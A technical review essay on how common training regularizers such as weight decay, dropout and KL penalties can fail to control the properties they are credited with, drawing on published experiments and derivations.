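# Training regularizers in machine learning that did not control what they were trusted to control

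## What a regularizer is, and three ways it can fail to control a property

A regularizer is a term or rule that developers add to training to favour models with some property beyond fitting the data or earning reward. The property might be simplicity, honest uncertainty, continued exploration, or closeness to a trusted model. Five regularizers are especially common. Weight decay shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step, and dropout switches off randomly chosen units. Clipped policy updates are meant to limit how far one round of training changes a model's behaviour. Entropy bonuses add reward for keeping choices spread out, and KL penalties subtract reward for departing from an earlier model. Each came into use with an account of what it would control, but a method can improve results even if that account is wrong.

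Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers (2017), in *Regularization for Deep Learning*, report that the older literature on neural networks used the word only for a penalty term in the training objective. They define it as any supplementary technique meant to improve results on test data, including changes to the data, the architecture and the training procedure. Researchers who train language models use the word even more broadly, to include terms that keep a model near its starting point.

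### Losses, penalties and constraints

Consider a network that labels photographs. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, written together as θ. A loss function L(θ) scores how badly the network's outputs match the correct labels. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and moves the weights a short distance the other way. With η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move, one gradient step is

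θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

and training repeats it many thousands of times.

The usual way to bring in a regularizer is to minimize L(θ) + αR(θ) instead. Here R is the controlled quantity, the number that the regularizer should push on, and α is the coefficient, which sets how strongly R counts against the main objective. Let R be half the sum of the squared weights. The gradient of R is then θ itself, and the step becomes, as in Princeton University's *DL lecture3 regularization I*, a set of lecture slides,

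θ ← (1 − ηα)θ − η∇L(θ).

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a coefficient of 0.01, the first factor multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, which is why the method is called weight decay. In Kukačka and colleagues' scheme, a regularization term may depend on anything except the correct answers. The term above does not measure how well the network labels photographs, so an argument or experiment outside the formula has to establish any link between small weights and good labels on new photographs.

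A penalty's coefficient sets how the penalized property R trades off against the loss L, not how large R can be. A hard constraint does set that limit: minimize L subject to R ≤ ε. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example where the two problems never share a solution. The constrained problem is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. Its solution is x = π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5 and cos x is about 0.87. The penalized problem is to minimize cos x + c sin x over the same interval. This sum is concave, so its minimum is always at an endpoint and never at π/6, whatever the value of c. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is 0 but cos x is 1, higher than the constraint requires. At c = 1 the two endpoints tie.

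Ramirez and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in a neural network classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between roughly 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then tried a Lagrangian method, which raises the coefficient during training while the model violates the constraint and lowers it when the model satisfies the constraint with room to spare. This method reached the target for 15 of 20 settings of its own step size, with 84% accuracy against 74% for the closest penalized run. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a working coefficient, so the experiment is evidence that tuning the coefficient can be laborious, not that it is impossible.

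They also concede that penalties may suit regularizers and soft preferences, where nobody has a threshold in mind. That seems right, since a developer who would merely like smaller weights loses little by using a penalty. Problems arise when people rely on the penalty as if it guaranteed a certain level. But a model can satisfy even a hard constraint on the training data and violate it on new data, and perfect compliance still controls only R, which may not be what the developer cared about.

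### Policies, entropy and KL divergence

Several of the regularizers are used in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions instead of from correct answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

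For a language model, the policy is the network itself. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The model usually gets a single reward for the complete answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained on people's preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

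Two quantities describe such probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out they are:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x).

Suppose only two tokens are possible and the policy gives them probabilities p = (0.9, 0.1). The entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.325 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). For q = (0.5, 0.5), the entropy is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two tokens. An entropy bonus adds a multiple of the entropy to the reward, so q gets a larger bonus than p.

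The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)].

For the same pair this is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or 0.368 nats. Reversing the order gives 0.5 ln (0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln (0.5/0.1), or 0.511 nats. The values differ because the first-named distribution supplies the weights for the average. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. It is not a true distance, though people often call it "KL distance", because a true distance would be the same in both directions.

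A KL penalty needs something to measure from. The reference model is a fixed earlier model that the trained policy pays for departing from. According to Lambert, it is most often the model as it stood after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests, though a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning can also serve. Writing π for the policy, r for the reward and β for the coefficient, the objective is to maximize

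E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E[r] is the average reward over the policy's own answers. With the policy named first, the penalty is large when the policy gives high probability to text that the reference model rates as very unlikely. Lambert describes this as the most popular regularizer in RLHF as of 2026, and notes that researchers speak of spending a "KL budget".

β does not cap the divergence, although the phrase suggests that it does. The policy that maximizes this objective gives each token a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). Suppose the reference is q, and the reward is 1 for the first token and 0 for the second. At β = 0.455, the best policy is exactly p, at a divergence of 0.368 nats. If the rewards double and β stays the same, the best policy gives the first token a probability of 0.988, and the divergence rises to 0.627 nats. A developer who wants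 a fixed limit has to measure the divergence during training and either stop when it reaches the limit or adjust β along the way.

### Where control can break

Saying that a regularizer "controls" something conflates three things: the coded term, which produces a gradient; the controlled quantity, such as weight size, entropy or KL divergence; and the target property, which is what practitioners want, such as generalization, exploration or good behaviour. The regularizer controls the target property only if the code changes the quantity and that change in turn changes the property as intended.

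Social scientists have long made a similar distinction. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) separate a construct, an abstraction such as socioeconomic status that nobody can observe directly, from its operationalization, the measurable stand-in and the assumptions that connect the two. One of their examples, from Human Rights Watch, is the British benefits system Universal Credit, which totalled the wages a claimant received within a rolling one-month window. Someone who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose support as a result. The total could therefore differ from the claimant's monthly income, and even an accurate monthly income would have been only a rough guide to socioeconomic status. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that people must state and test such assumptions before using the measurements,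 and the same applies to training terms.

Three breaks are possible in a regularizer.

A regularizer's code may fail to change the quantity it was written to change. For example, there are too many possible answers to compute an exact KL divergence over whole answers, so programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that an estimate that is right on average can still produce a gradient that is not the gradient of the KL divergence. This failure is the easiest of the three to find, because one can log the quantity during training and compare it with a run that leaves the term out.

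The quantity a regularizer acts on may change while the property it is meant to control does not. Logging the quantity will not reveal this, because the number looks just as the developer hoped. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of a teacher who alters students' grades, which improves the metric although nobody has learned anything. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The same failure can happen in training without any dishonesty, because gradient descent follows whatever local route lowers the combined objective and does not favour the one the designer intended. Only testing the property directly, at several settings of the quantity, can show whether the two change together.

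The regularizer may have controlled the property only under an assumption that later stopped holding. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule that is correct at low altitude is wrong higher up. In their account, selecting hard on a metric moves a system into the region where the rule fails. A regularizer's assumption can fail without such selection, because developers change the optimizer, the architecture or the length of training and keep the old term. The original evidence may have been sound when it was published. The remedy is to repeat the old test under current conditions, but people tend to skip this because it brings little credit.

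None of these breaks proves harm by itself. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account in which Goodhart's effect varies in strength, and in the benign case the goal is still reached even though the proxy is imperfect. The damage a break does in a given system has to be measured.

### Useful is not the same as controlling

Batch normalization, introduced in 2015, shows that a technique can be useful without controlling the property it is meant to control. It rescales the inputs to a network's layers so that they have a fixed mean and variance over each small batch of data. Its inventors, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", the constant change in each layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. Networks with batch normalization trained faster and scored better, and this explanation spread along with the technique.

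Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by training an image classifier with batch normalization and injecting random noise after the normalization layers. The noise's mean and variance changed at every step, which made the layers' inputs less stable than those of an unnormalized network. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalized network without noise, and better than the unnormalized one. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all. The researchers also measured how much each layer's gradient changed when the preceding layers updated, and found that this shift was similar or greater with batch normalization. They proposed a different explanation, that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights move.

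Ioffe and Szegedy may have meant something other than the gradient measure used in the test, but their paper never specified how to measure the change in distributions, as Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) observe in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. If the test doesn't apply to their claim for that reason, the claim was too vague to rely on. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls batch normalization useful but judges that its original motivation seems invalid. It adds that the idea deserves no more criticism than the thousands of similarly vague claims that appear in the technical literature every year.

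A regularizer can improve results without controlling the property it was trusted to control, so evidence that it doesn't control the property does not refute the improvement. Nor does a better benchmark score show that the regularizer works as intended, because the score may have risen for another reason. Lipton and Steinhardt cite work by Melis and colleagues on language models, in which gains that earlier papers had credited to new architectures turned out to come from more careful tuning of training settings. Similarly, if a regularizer is added at the same time as the learning rate is retuned, it can be credited with gains that came from the retuning.

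Each case therefore depends on exactly what someone claimed, who claimed it, and on what evidence. The person who overstated a method is often not its inventor. Lipton and Steinhardt quote a later paper that treats a conjecture, that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train, as "well-known". They praise the paper that introduced dropout for keeping its long speculation about a likeness between dropout and sexual reproduction in a section marked "Motivation". Anyone who later repeated the analogy as a finding would be claiming more than dropout's inventors did.

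## Weight decay: from limiting capacity to setting the learning rate (1991–2026)

The original argument for weight decay was that small weights make a function simpler, and so less likely to fit the noise in its training data. In a model with one input x, one weight w and output wx, changing x by 0.01 moves the output by 1 if w is 100, but by only 0.01 if w is 1. A network that has to pass exactly through a scatter of noisy points needs steep slopes between them, and steep slopes need large weights, so penalizing large weights should push the network towards a smoother curve that fits less of the noise. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) count a 1991 paper by Anders Krogh and John Hertz among the earliest systematic studies of weight decay for neural networks.

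Statistical learning theory formalized this explanation using capacity, a measure of how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary labels. If training can only return functions from a low-capacity class, with enough data the training error will probably be close to the error on new examples. Peter Bartlett proved in 1998 that, for networks with S-shaped activation functions, limiting the size of the weights at each unit limits a form of capacity, however many units the network has. On this reading, weight decay works by confining the network to a low-capacity class.

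Nobody disputes that weight decay makes weights smaller. The doubtful step is the one from small weights to low capacity.

### Networks that memorize random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested that step in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with one chosen at random. No rule connects such labels to the pictures, so a network can fit them only by memorizing, and on new pictures it can do no better than chance, or 10%. A low-capacity learner would do badly on the training data too, because it could not memorize 50,000 arbitrary labels. The networks memorized them easily, with no change to the learning rate. A small version of Inception, a convolutional image classifier, scored 100% on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test images.

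Most of these runs used no explicit regularizer. With weight decay, Inception and some plain fully connected networks still fitted the random labels perfectly, though a small version of AlexNet, an older convolutional design, failed to converge. In a repeat of the test on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception model still learned 87.8% of the random labels with weight decay alone, compared with 95.2% with no regularizer.

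The researchers also measured how much the regularizers improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the true labels. These are the accuracies, in per cent. Random cropping is a form of data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images.

| Network | Random cropping | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | yes | 89.05 | 89.31 |
| Inception | no | 86.03 | 85.75 |
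| Inception without batch normalization | no | 83.00 | 82.00 |
| AlexNet | yes | 81.22 | 79.66 |
| AlexNet | no | 77.36 | 76.07 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | no | 53.35 | 52.39 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | no | 50.39 | 50.51 |

On ImageNet they switched three regularizers on and off, including dropout:

| Data augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
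|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 92.18 | 77.84 |
| yes | no | no | 92.33 | 72.95 |
| no | no | yes | 90.60 | 67.18 |
| no | no | no | 99.53 | 59.80 |

On CIFAR-10, the effect of weight decay ranged from lowering accuracy by 0.3 points to raising it by 1.6. On ImageNet without augmentation, it raised accuracy by 7.4 points. D'Angelo and colleagues later summarized the ImageNet gain as 1–2%, but that range fits the CIFAR-10 results instead. With no regularizer, the ImageNet network still classified 59.8% of new photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error", and that it behaves more like a tuning parameter.

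The random-label experiment rules out the possibility that a network's nominal capacity is enormous but training only ever reaches a small, simple part of it. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a philosophical analysis of the debate. If training could reach only a simple class of functions, the training error on random labels would have been high. It was almost zero, so the reachable class is not simple either.

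Sterkenburg and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "simplicity". The classical theorems concern the capacity of a whole class of functions. Newer explanations of why networks generalize concern the individual function that training selects, which is considered simple because its weight vector has a small norm, or length. The three philosophers know of no theorem that connects an individual function's norm to its performance on new data, and in their view the newer explanations rely on the word "simplicity" where the older ones relied on a theorem. Bounds that include the trained network's norm use it to select a class of functions, and the proof is then about that class. For networks that fit their training data perfectly, these bounds are typically too loose to rule anything out.

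When a linear model starts from zero weights and fits its data exactly, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest norm. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues computed that solution for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. On raw pixels, its norm was about 220 and its test error was 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. The two norms come from different representations of the same images, so comparing them directly is questionable, but this dependence on representation is also a reason not to treat norm as a measure of simplicity.

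The classical theory is still mathematically correct. Low capacity guarantees a small gap between training and test error, though a network without that guarantee may still do well. The random-label results showed that the guarantee did not apply to these networks, which left the gains in the tables unexplained.

### Why the penalty cannot simplify a normalized layer

van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, found an explanation for networks with batch normalization. Suppose a unit multiplies a batch of inputs X by its weight vector w, giving results with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Batch normalization turns them into

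(Xw − μ) / σ.

Now multiply w by any positive number s. Then Xw, μ and σ all grow by the factor s, which cancels. The unit's output is exactly what it was, and so is the loss:

L(sw) = L(w).

A layer is scale-invariant if multiplying its weights by any positive number leaves the network's function unchanged. The usual penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ is the coefficient and ‖w‖ is the norm of the layer's weights. Shrinking the weights to a tenth of their size cuts the penalty to a hundredth, but the network still computes the same function. Because the layer can compute any of its functions with tiny weights, the penalty cannot favour simpler functions, whatever the value of λ.

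It does affect training. Differentiating both sides of L(sw) = L(w) with respect to w gives

∇L(sw) = ∇L(w) / s,

so halving the weights doubles the gradient. Since only the direction of w matters, the useful measure of a training step is its length relative to the length of w. With half the norm, the step is twice as long and the vector half as long, so the direction turns four times as far. The effective learning rate is accordingly

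η_eff = η / ‖w‖².

Weight decay raises the effective learning rate by shrinking the weights. Van Laarhoven remarks that this contradicts the intuition that a regularizer should make a model more stable.

How far the weights shrink depends on a balance. Because the loss does not change along the direction of w, the gradient is always at a right angle to w. By Pythagoras's theorem, each gradient step makes the vector longer, adding η²‖∇L‖² to its squared length. Write c for the size of the gradient when the norm is 1, so that at other norms it is c/‖w‖. The amount added is then η²c²/‖w‖². Weight decay multiplies w by (1 − ηλ), which removes about 2ηλ‖w‖² from the squared length. The two effects are equal when

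2ηλ‖w‖² = η²c² / ‖w‖², or ‖w‖⁴ = ηc² / (2λ).

The norm therefore settles at a level proportional to (η/λ)^(1/4). Putting this into the formula for the effective learning rate gives

η_eff = √(2ηλ) / c,

which is proportional to √(ηλ).

Van Laarhoven's paper prints √(η/λ) instead. That cannot be right, because dividing η by a squared norm proportional to √(η/λ) gives √(ηλ). The printed version would also mean that more weight decay lowers the effective learning rate, the opposite of what he had just argued. Chiley, Sharapov and colleagues (2019) confirmed the correction with a separate derivation in *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks*, obtaining √(2ηλ) for the relative size of a step at equilibrium. They also criticized van Laarhoven for assuming that gradients do not pass through the calculation of the mean and variance, though dropping this assumption does not change the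 dependence on η and λ.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0005, √(2ηλ) is 0.01, so each step moves the weights by about 1% of their norm. Quadrupling either setting raises this to 2%, because once the norm has settled, the relative step size depends only on their product. Without weight decay, the norm keeps growing and the effective learning rate drifts towards zero, which amounts to an unplanned learning-rate schedule.

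Van Laarhoven checked the theory on CIFAR-10 with a network of four convolutional layers. The best learning rate was inversely proportional to λ, as expected if their product is what matters. When he reset the weights to norm 1 after every step, the choice of λ hardly mattered unless λ was very large.

Chiley and colleagues concluded that weight decay has no regularizing effect in such layers and only corrects for the growth of the weights. This is true in the sense that the penalty does not restrict which functions the layer can compute. But weight decay changes the learning rate, which can affect how well a network does on new data.

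### Which layers the benefit comes from

The derivation covers only weights whose output goes straight into a normalization step, so it normally excludes the output layer. Batch normalization also adds a learned scale and shift, which are not directly normalized. Van Laarhoven argued that in networks with rectified linear units, the next normalized layer cancels most of these scales too, so the penalty has a real effect only on the last layer's scales. The derivation does not apply to networks without batch normalization, such as the AlexNet that failed to memorize random labels.

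In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested which layers of a network benefit from weight decay. They trained ResNet32, a 32-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses a small batch of examples, weight decay raised test accuracy from 73.6% to 77.7%. Every layer except the top one had batch normalization, so the penalty could limit the function only in the top layer. They then applied weight decay to the top layer alone, to the other layers alone, to both and to neither. Adding it to the top layer made no visible difference. Nearly all the benefit came from the other layers, where weight decay should have had no effect if it worked by limiting the function.

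Zhang, Wang and colleagues' next experiment is more convincing because it removed weight decay but kept its effect on the norm. They trained one network with weight decay and recorded the norm of each layer after every epoch (one pass through the training data). They then trained a second network without weight decay, rescaling its layers to the recorded norms after each epoch. Rescaling a normalized layer changes its effective learning rate but not the network's predictions. The second network recovered almost the whole gain from weight decay, and adding weight decay to the top layer closed the remaining gap. They think the gain comes from the higher effective learning rate, which makes training noisier, since earlier work had found that such noise improves results on new data.

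This was one of their three mechanisms. The other two concern K-FAC, an optimizer that also uses an estimate of the loss function's curvature. For linear networks trained with one version of K-FAC, weight decay amounts to penalizing how sharply the outputs respond to changes in the input, and in their experiments it also reduced that response in nonlinear networks. Something like the 1991 idea holds here, but it depends on the optimizer. The last mechanism arises because K-FAC adds a fixed constant to its curvature estimate for stability. If the weights grow large, the constant outweighs the estimate and K-FAC becomes ordinary gradient descent. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the weights small.

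D'Angelo and colleagues later showed, without relying on scale invariance, that weight norm does not determine test error. They trained image classifiers with the same weight decay but different initial learning rates, then lowered the learning rate to 0.001 in every run. Some runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and so the same value of the penalized objective, but different test errors. If small weights made a network generalize, these runs should have done equally well. The best results came only from runs that had started with a high learning rate.

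Their own explanation starts from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering this loss towards zero by making its weights larger and its predictions more confident. The gradients and the noise in them then shrink towards zero too. Weight decay limits the size of the weights, so the loss stays above zero and the noise continues. They conjecture that this noise steers training towards solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. In their experiments, test error depended mainly on the product ηλ, which also appears in the corrected formula for normalized layers. The best value was around 0.005 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The conjecture remains unproved, and some measurements made after they lowered the learning rate contradicted its prediction.

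### Under Adam, weight decay and the L2 penalty differ

The equivalence between weight decay and a penalty on the squared weights (the L2 penalty) breaks down under Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Call that estimate v and the current gradient of the loss g. Leaving out momentum, which averages gradients over recent steps, an L2 penalty gives the update

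θ ← θ − η(g + λθ)/v.

The division by v applies to the penalty as well as to the gradient. Suppose one weight has gradients of typical size 10 and another of typical size 0.1. The penalty then shrinks the first weight at a hundredth of the rate of the second, so the weights with the largest gradients escape most of it. Decoupled weight decay leaves the shrinkage outside the division:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg/v.

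In 2017, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter proposed shrinking every weight by the same fraction, and Adam with this decoupled weight decay became known as AdamW. They found that it gave far better results on new data than the L2 penalty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues confirmed this on image classifiers, where weight decay beat the L2 penalty in every setting in which the two differ.

The L2 penalty failed under Adam because of its implementation. Developers had written a term to shrink all weights in proportion to their size, but the optimizer changed its effect. Similar mistakes still occur. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, report that some training frameworks still use the coupled form. They also warn that a popular implementation of Signum, an optimizer that uses only the signs of averaged gradients, becomes ineffective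 with weight decay, and supply a decoupled version.

The repair also weakened the old justification. Under AdamW, the shrinkage is no longer the gradient of a fixed penalty on the weights, so one cannot read it as a trade-off between fit and simplicity in a single objective. The older vocabulary is still in use. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), a study of small language models trained on strings from artificial grammars, describes its use of AdamW as an "ℓ2 penalty" and as one of several choices that "constrain effective capacity". It follows a common convention of applying the decay to embeddings and weight matrices but not to biases or the scale parameters of the normalization layers.

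### Language models that see their data once

Language models pose a more basic problem for the view that weight decay works by limiting capacity. Large models typically train on most of their text only once, so each new batch works as a test on unseen text and the model has little chance to overfit. Yet Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in their 2020 paper on GPT-3 that weight decay provided "a small amount of regularization".

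D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, on web text with and without weight decay. Even without it, the gap between training loss and validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) was close to zero, so a regularizer had almost no overfitting to reduce. Yet the final training loss was lower with weight decay coefficients of 0.1 and 0.3 than with none. Limiting a model's capacity should make the training data harder to fit, so the lower training loss points to some other effect.

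D'Angelo and colleagues proposed that weight decay was again acting through the learning rate. Language models are not fully scale-invariant, because they usually normalize the input to a block of layers, not the output of each weight matrix. Still, the researchers observed that gradients were larger when weights were smaller, much as in the invariant case. For Adam-like optimizers, which already rescale gradients, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖ instead of η/‖w‖². The researchers trained a model without weight decay on a learning-rate schedule that reproduced the effective rate of the runs with weight decay. The loss curves matched throughout training.

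The match held only when the computer stored numbers at full 32-bit precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that most developers use to save time and memory, the model without weight decay diverged partway through training. In separate runs with longer passages of text and a learning rate of 0.001, every bfloat16 run without weight decay diverged, while the same runs at full precision stayed stable. Bfloat16 keeps only seven bits for the fractional part of a number, so it represents large values coarsely. Weight decay therefore also helps keep bfloat16 training stable, a use that neither the reason given for using it in GPT-3 nor the learning-rate account includes.

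Later studies of single-pass training disagree on whether weight decay lowers the loss. Semenov and colleagues compared 11 optimizers on models of up to 720 million parameters and found that setting weight decay to zero gave much worse final losses than the usual 0.1. For most optimizers, the gap widened with longer training. Much of the advantage of one version of the optimizer Muon came from applying weight decay to all parameters, including the weight matrices, most of which the basic version left out. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens and saw no benefit from weight decay; training converged faster without it. If weight decay mainly sets the effective learning rate, its benefit should depend on how well the learning-rate schedule already suits the run, which may explain the disagreement.

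D'Angelo and colleagues wrote in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but in their conclusion they wrote "seldom". Their evidence can support only the weaker claim, because they trained no large models and did not study language models that see the same text many times.

### Repeated data and later fine-tuning

Developers who run short of good text can train on the same text for many epochs, but they then risk overfitting. Ni and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on one billion tokens for 96 epochs. For autoregressive models, which predict each token from those before it, removing weight decay severely worsened validation loss and benchmark scores. Removing it did much less harm to diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a passage, though they also finished better with weight decay.

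The usual weight decay coefficient of 0.1 may be too small for training on repeated data. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that it failed to stop autoregressive models from overfitting, and that results improved steadily as the coefficient rose to 0.5. This affected earlier studies that found diffusion models better than autoregressive models at learning from scarce data, because they had used 0.1 for both. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained both kinds on 100 million unique tokens with much stronger weight decay. The autoregressive model reached a validation loss of 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48, so diffusion no longer had an advantage. The autoregressive recipe also had a newly tuned learning rate and number of epochs, so its improvement cannot be attributed to weight decay alone. The diffusion recipe changed only the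 weight decay, and it improved as well.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) quantifies the relation with a loss formula in which a single coefficient represents the damage done by repeating data. As weight decay increased from 0.1 to 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0, this coefficient fell steadily, by a factor of 29 in all. Switching to a different text collection changed it by only 5%. But stronger weight decay also raised the lowest loss that the formula allows for a single pass. Classical theory describes this same trade-off between less overfitting and a worse fit.

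These results refute the broad claim that weight decay never prevents overfitting, but they do not by themselves show that it works by limiting capacity. Switching weight decay off also changes the effective learning rate, so comparing runs with and without it cannot separate the two effects. An experiment like the one Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran on image classifiers could separate them by training without weight decay, copying the weight norms from a run that has it, and checking whether the benefit remains.

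Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that weight decay affects more than the loss in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They pretrained models of up to four billion parameters with different weight decay coefficients, then fine-tuned them on a range of tasks. For one set of models, they also measured each finished model's loss on its own training text and on new text, and the gap between the two narrowed steadily as weight decay increased. D'Angelo and colleagues had found a gap close to zero in their small model, so larger runs may overfit slightly in a way that weight decay can reduce.

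Models pretrained with stronger weight decay also learned more from fine-tuning, sometimes despite a higher validation loss beforehand. The clearest case is a one-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 usually considered the best use of computing power. With coefficients of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, its validation losses after pretraining were 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706, so a developer going by validation loss would choose 0.1. After fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems, however, the model with 0.3 did best, and both it and the model with 1.0 did noticeably better than the one with 0.1. At 20 tokens per parameter, a coefficient of 1.0, ten times the default, was best for fine-tuning in all four models tested.

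Han and colleagues offer several possible reasons, one of which is close to the original idea of a simpler function. In a language model, the product of two weight matrices in the attention mechanism determines how much each token draws on the others. Kobayashi and colleagues had already shown that penalizing the size of both matrices is equivalent to a penalty that favours a product of low rank, which responds to fewer independent features of its input. Scale invariance does not cancel this effect. At a coefficient of 1.0 the measured rank fell by about half, but at the default of 0.1 the matrices stayed close to full rank. Weight decay can therefore simplify part of a language model, but barely does so at the strength most developers use. The link between lower rank and better fine-tuning is still a conjecture, and Han and colleagues did not test models of the largest size.

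Some practice in 2026 instead removes what is left of the penalty. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Apte (2026) argues that weight decay in large-scale training mainly controls the dynamics, and that its constant pull towards zero is a defect. If the loss is (a/2)(w − c)², its minimum is at w = c, but gradient descent with constant weight decay λ settles at ac/(a + λ), which is closer to zero. Apte treats this shift as an error, although it is the purpose of the method for someone who wants small weights. He reduces it by multiplying the weight decay by the current learning rate divided by its peak value, so that the pull fades faster than the step size as training ends. The largest model he tested, with 932 million parameters, matched the best validation loss of standard training in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000.

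Apte judged the method by validation loss in pretraining. A developer who relied on that measure would have chosen the wrong coefficient for Han and colleagues' one-billion-parameter model. Only fine-tuning can show whether weight decay that fades in this way also keeps a model easy to fine-tune.

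## Dropout as a measure of uncertainty (2015–2025)

Nitish Srivastava and colleagues proposed dropout in 2014 as a way to reduce overfitting with little extra computation. Dropout randomly switches off units at each training step, so that no unit can come to depend on particular other units. If each unit is kept with probability p, the dropout rate is 1 − p. After training, the standard procedure is to keep every unit and multiply the weights by p, which leaves the average input to the next layer unchanged.

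A linear model shows why dropout counts as a regularizer. Let the output be f = Σ zᵢθᵢ, where each zᵢ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and let the target be y. Averaged over the random masks z, the squared error is

E[(f − y)²] = (pΣθᵢ − y)² + p(1 − p)Σθᵢ².

The first term measures how well the average prediction fits. The second penalizes the squared weights, as weight decay does, and its coefficient depends only on p.

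From 2015, researchers also used dropout to estimate a model's uncertainty. In this method, called Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, they left dropout on after training, ran the network many times on the same input, and took the spread of the outputs as the model's uncertainty. Changing the dropout rate easily changes the spread. The test of the method is whether the spread is large where the model lacks data and small where it has plenty.

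### The argument that dropout is Bayesian inference

After a thousand flips of a fair coin, an observer knows the probability of heads quite precisely but still cannot predict the next flip. The remaining doubt about the probability is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and should shrink as data accumulate. The doubt about the next flip is aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot remove.

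Bayesian statistics handles epistemic uncertainty by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible weights of a network, and updating it on the data to get a posterior. The final prediction averages the predictions made with different weights from the posterior, which vary most where the data leave the weights undetermined. A neural network's posterior is too complicated to compute, so variational inference approximates it with a distribution q from a simpler family, chosen to minimize the KL divergence from q to the posterior.

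Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, which first circulated in 2015, chose a family that matches dropout exactly. Each layer has a matrix M of adjustable weights, and a random draw from q keeps each column of M with probability p and sets it to zero otherwise. Zeroing a column has the same effect as switching off the unit that feeds it. Finding the best q means minimizing

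−E_q[ln P(data | weights)] + KL(q‖prior).

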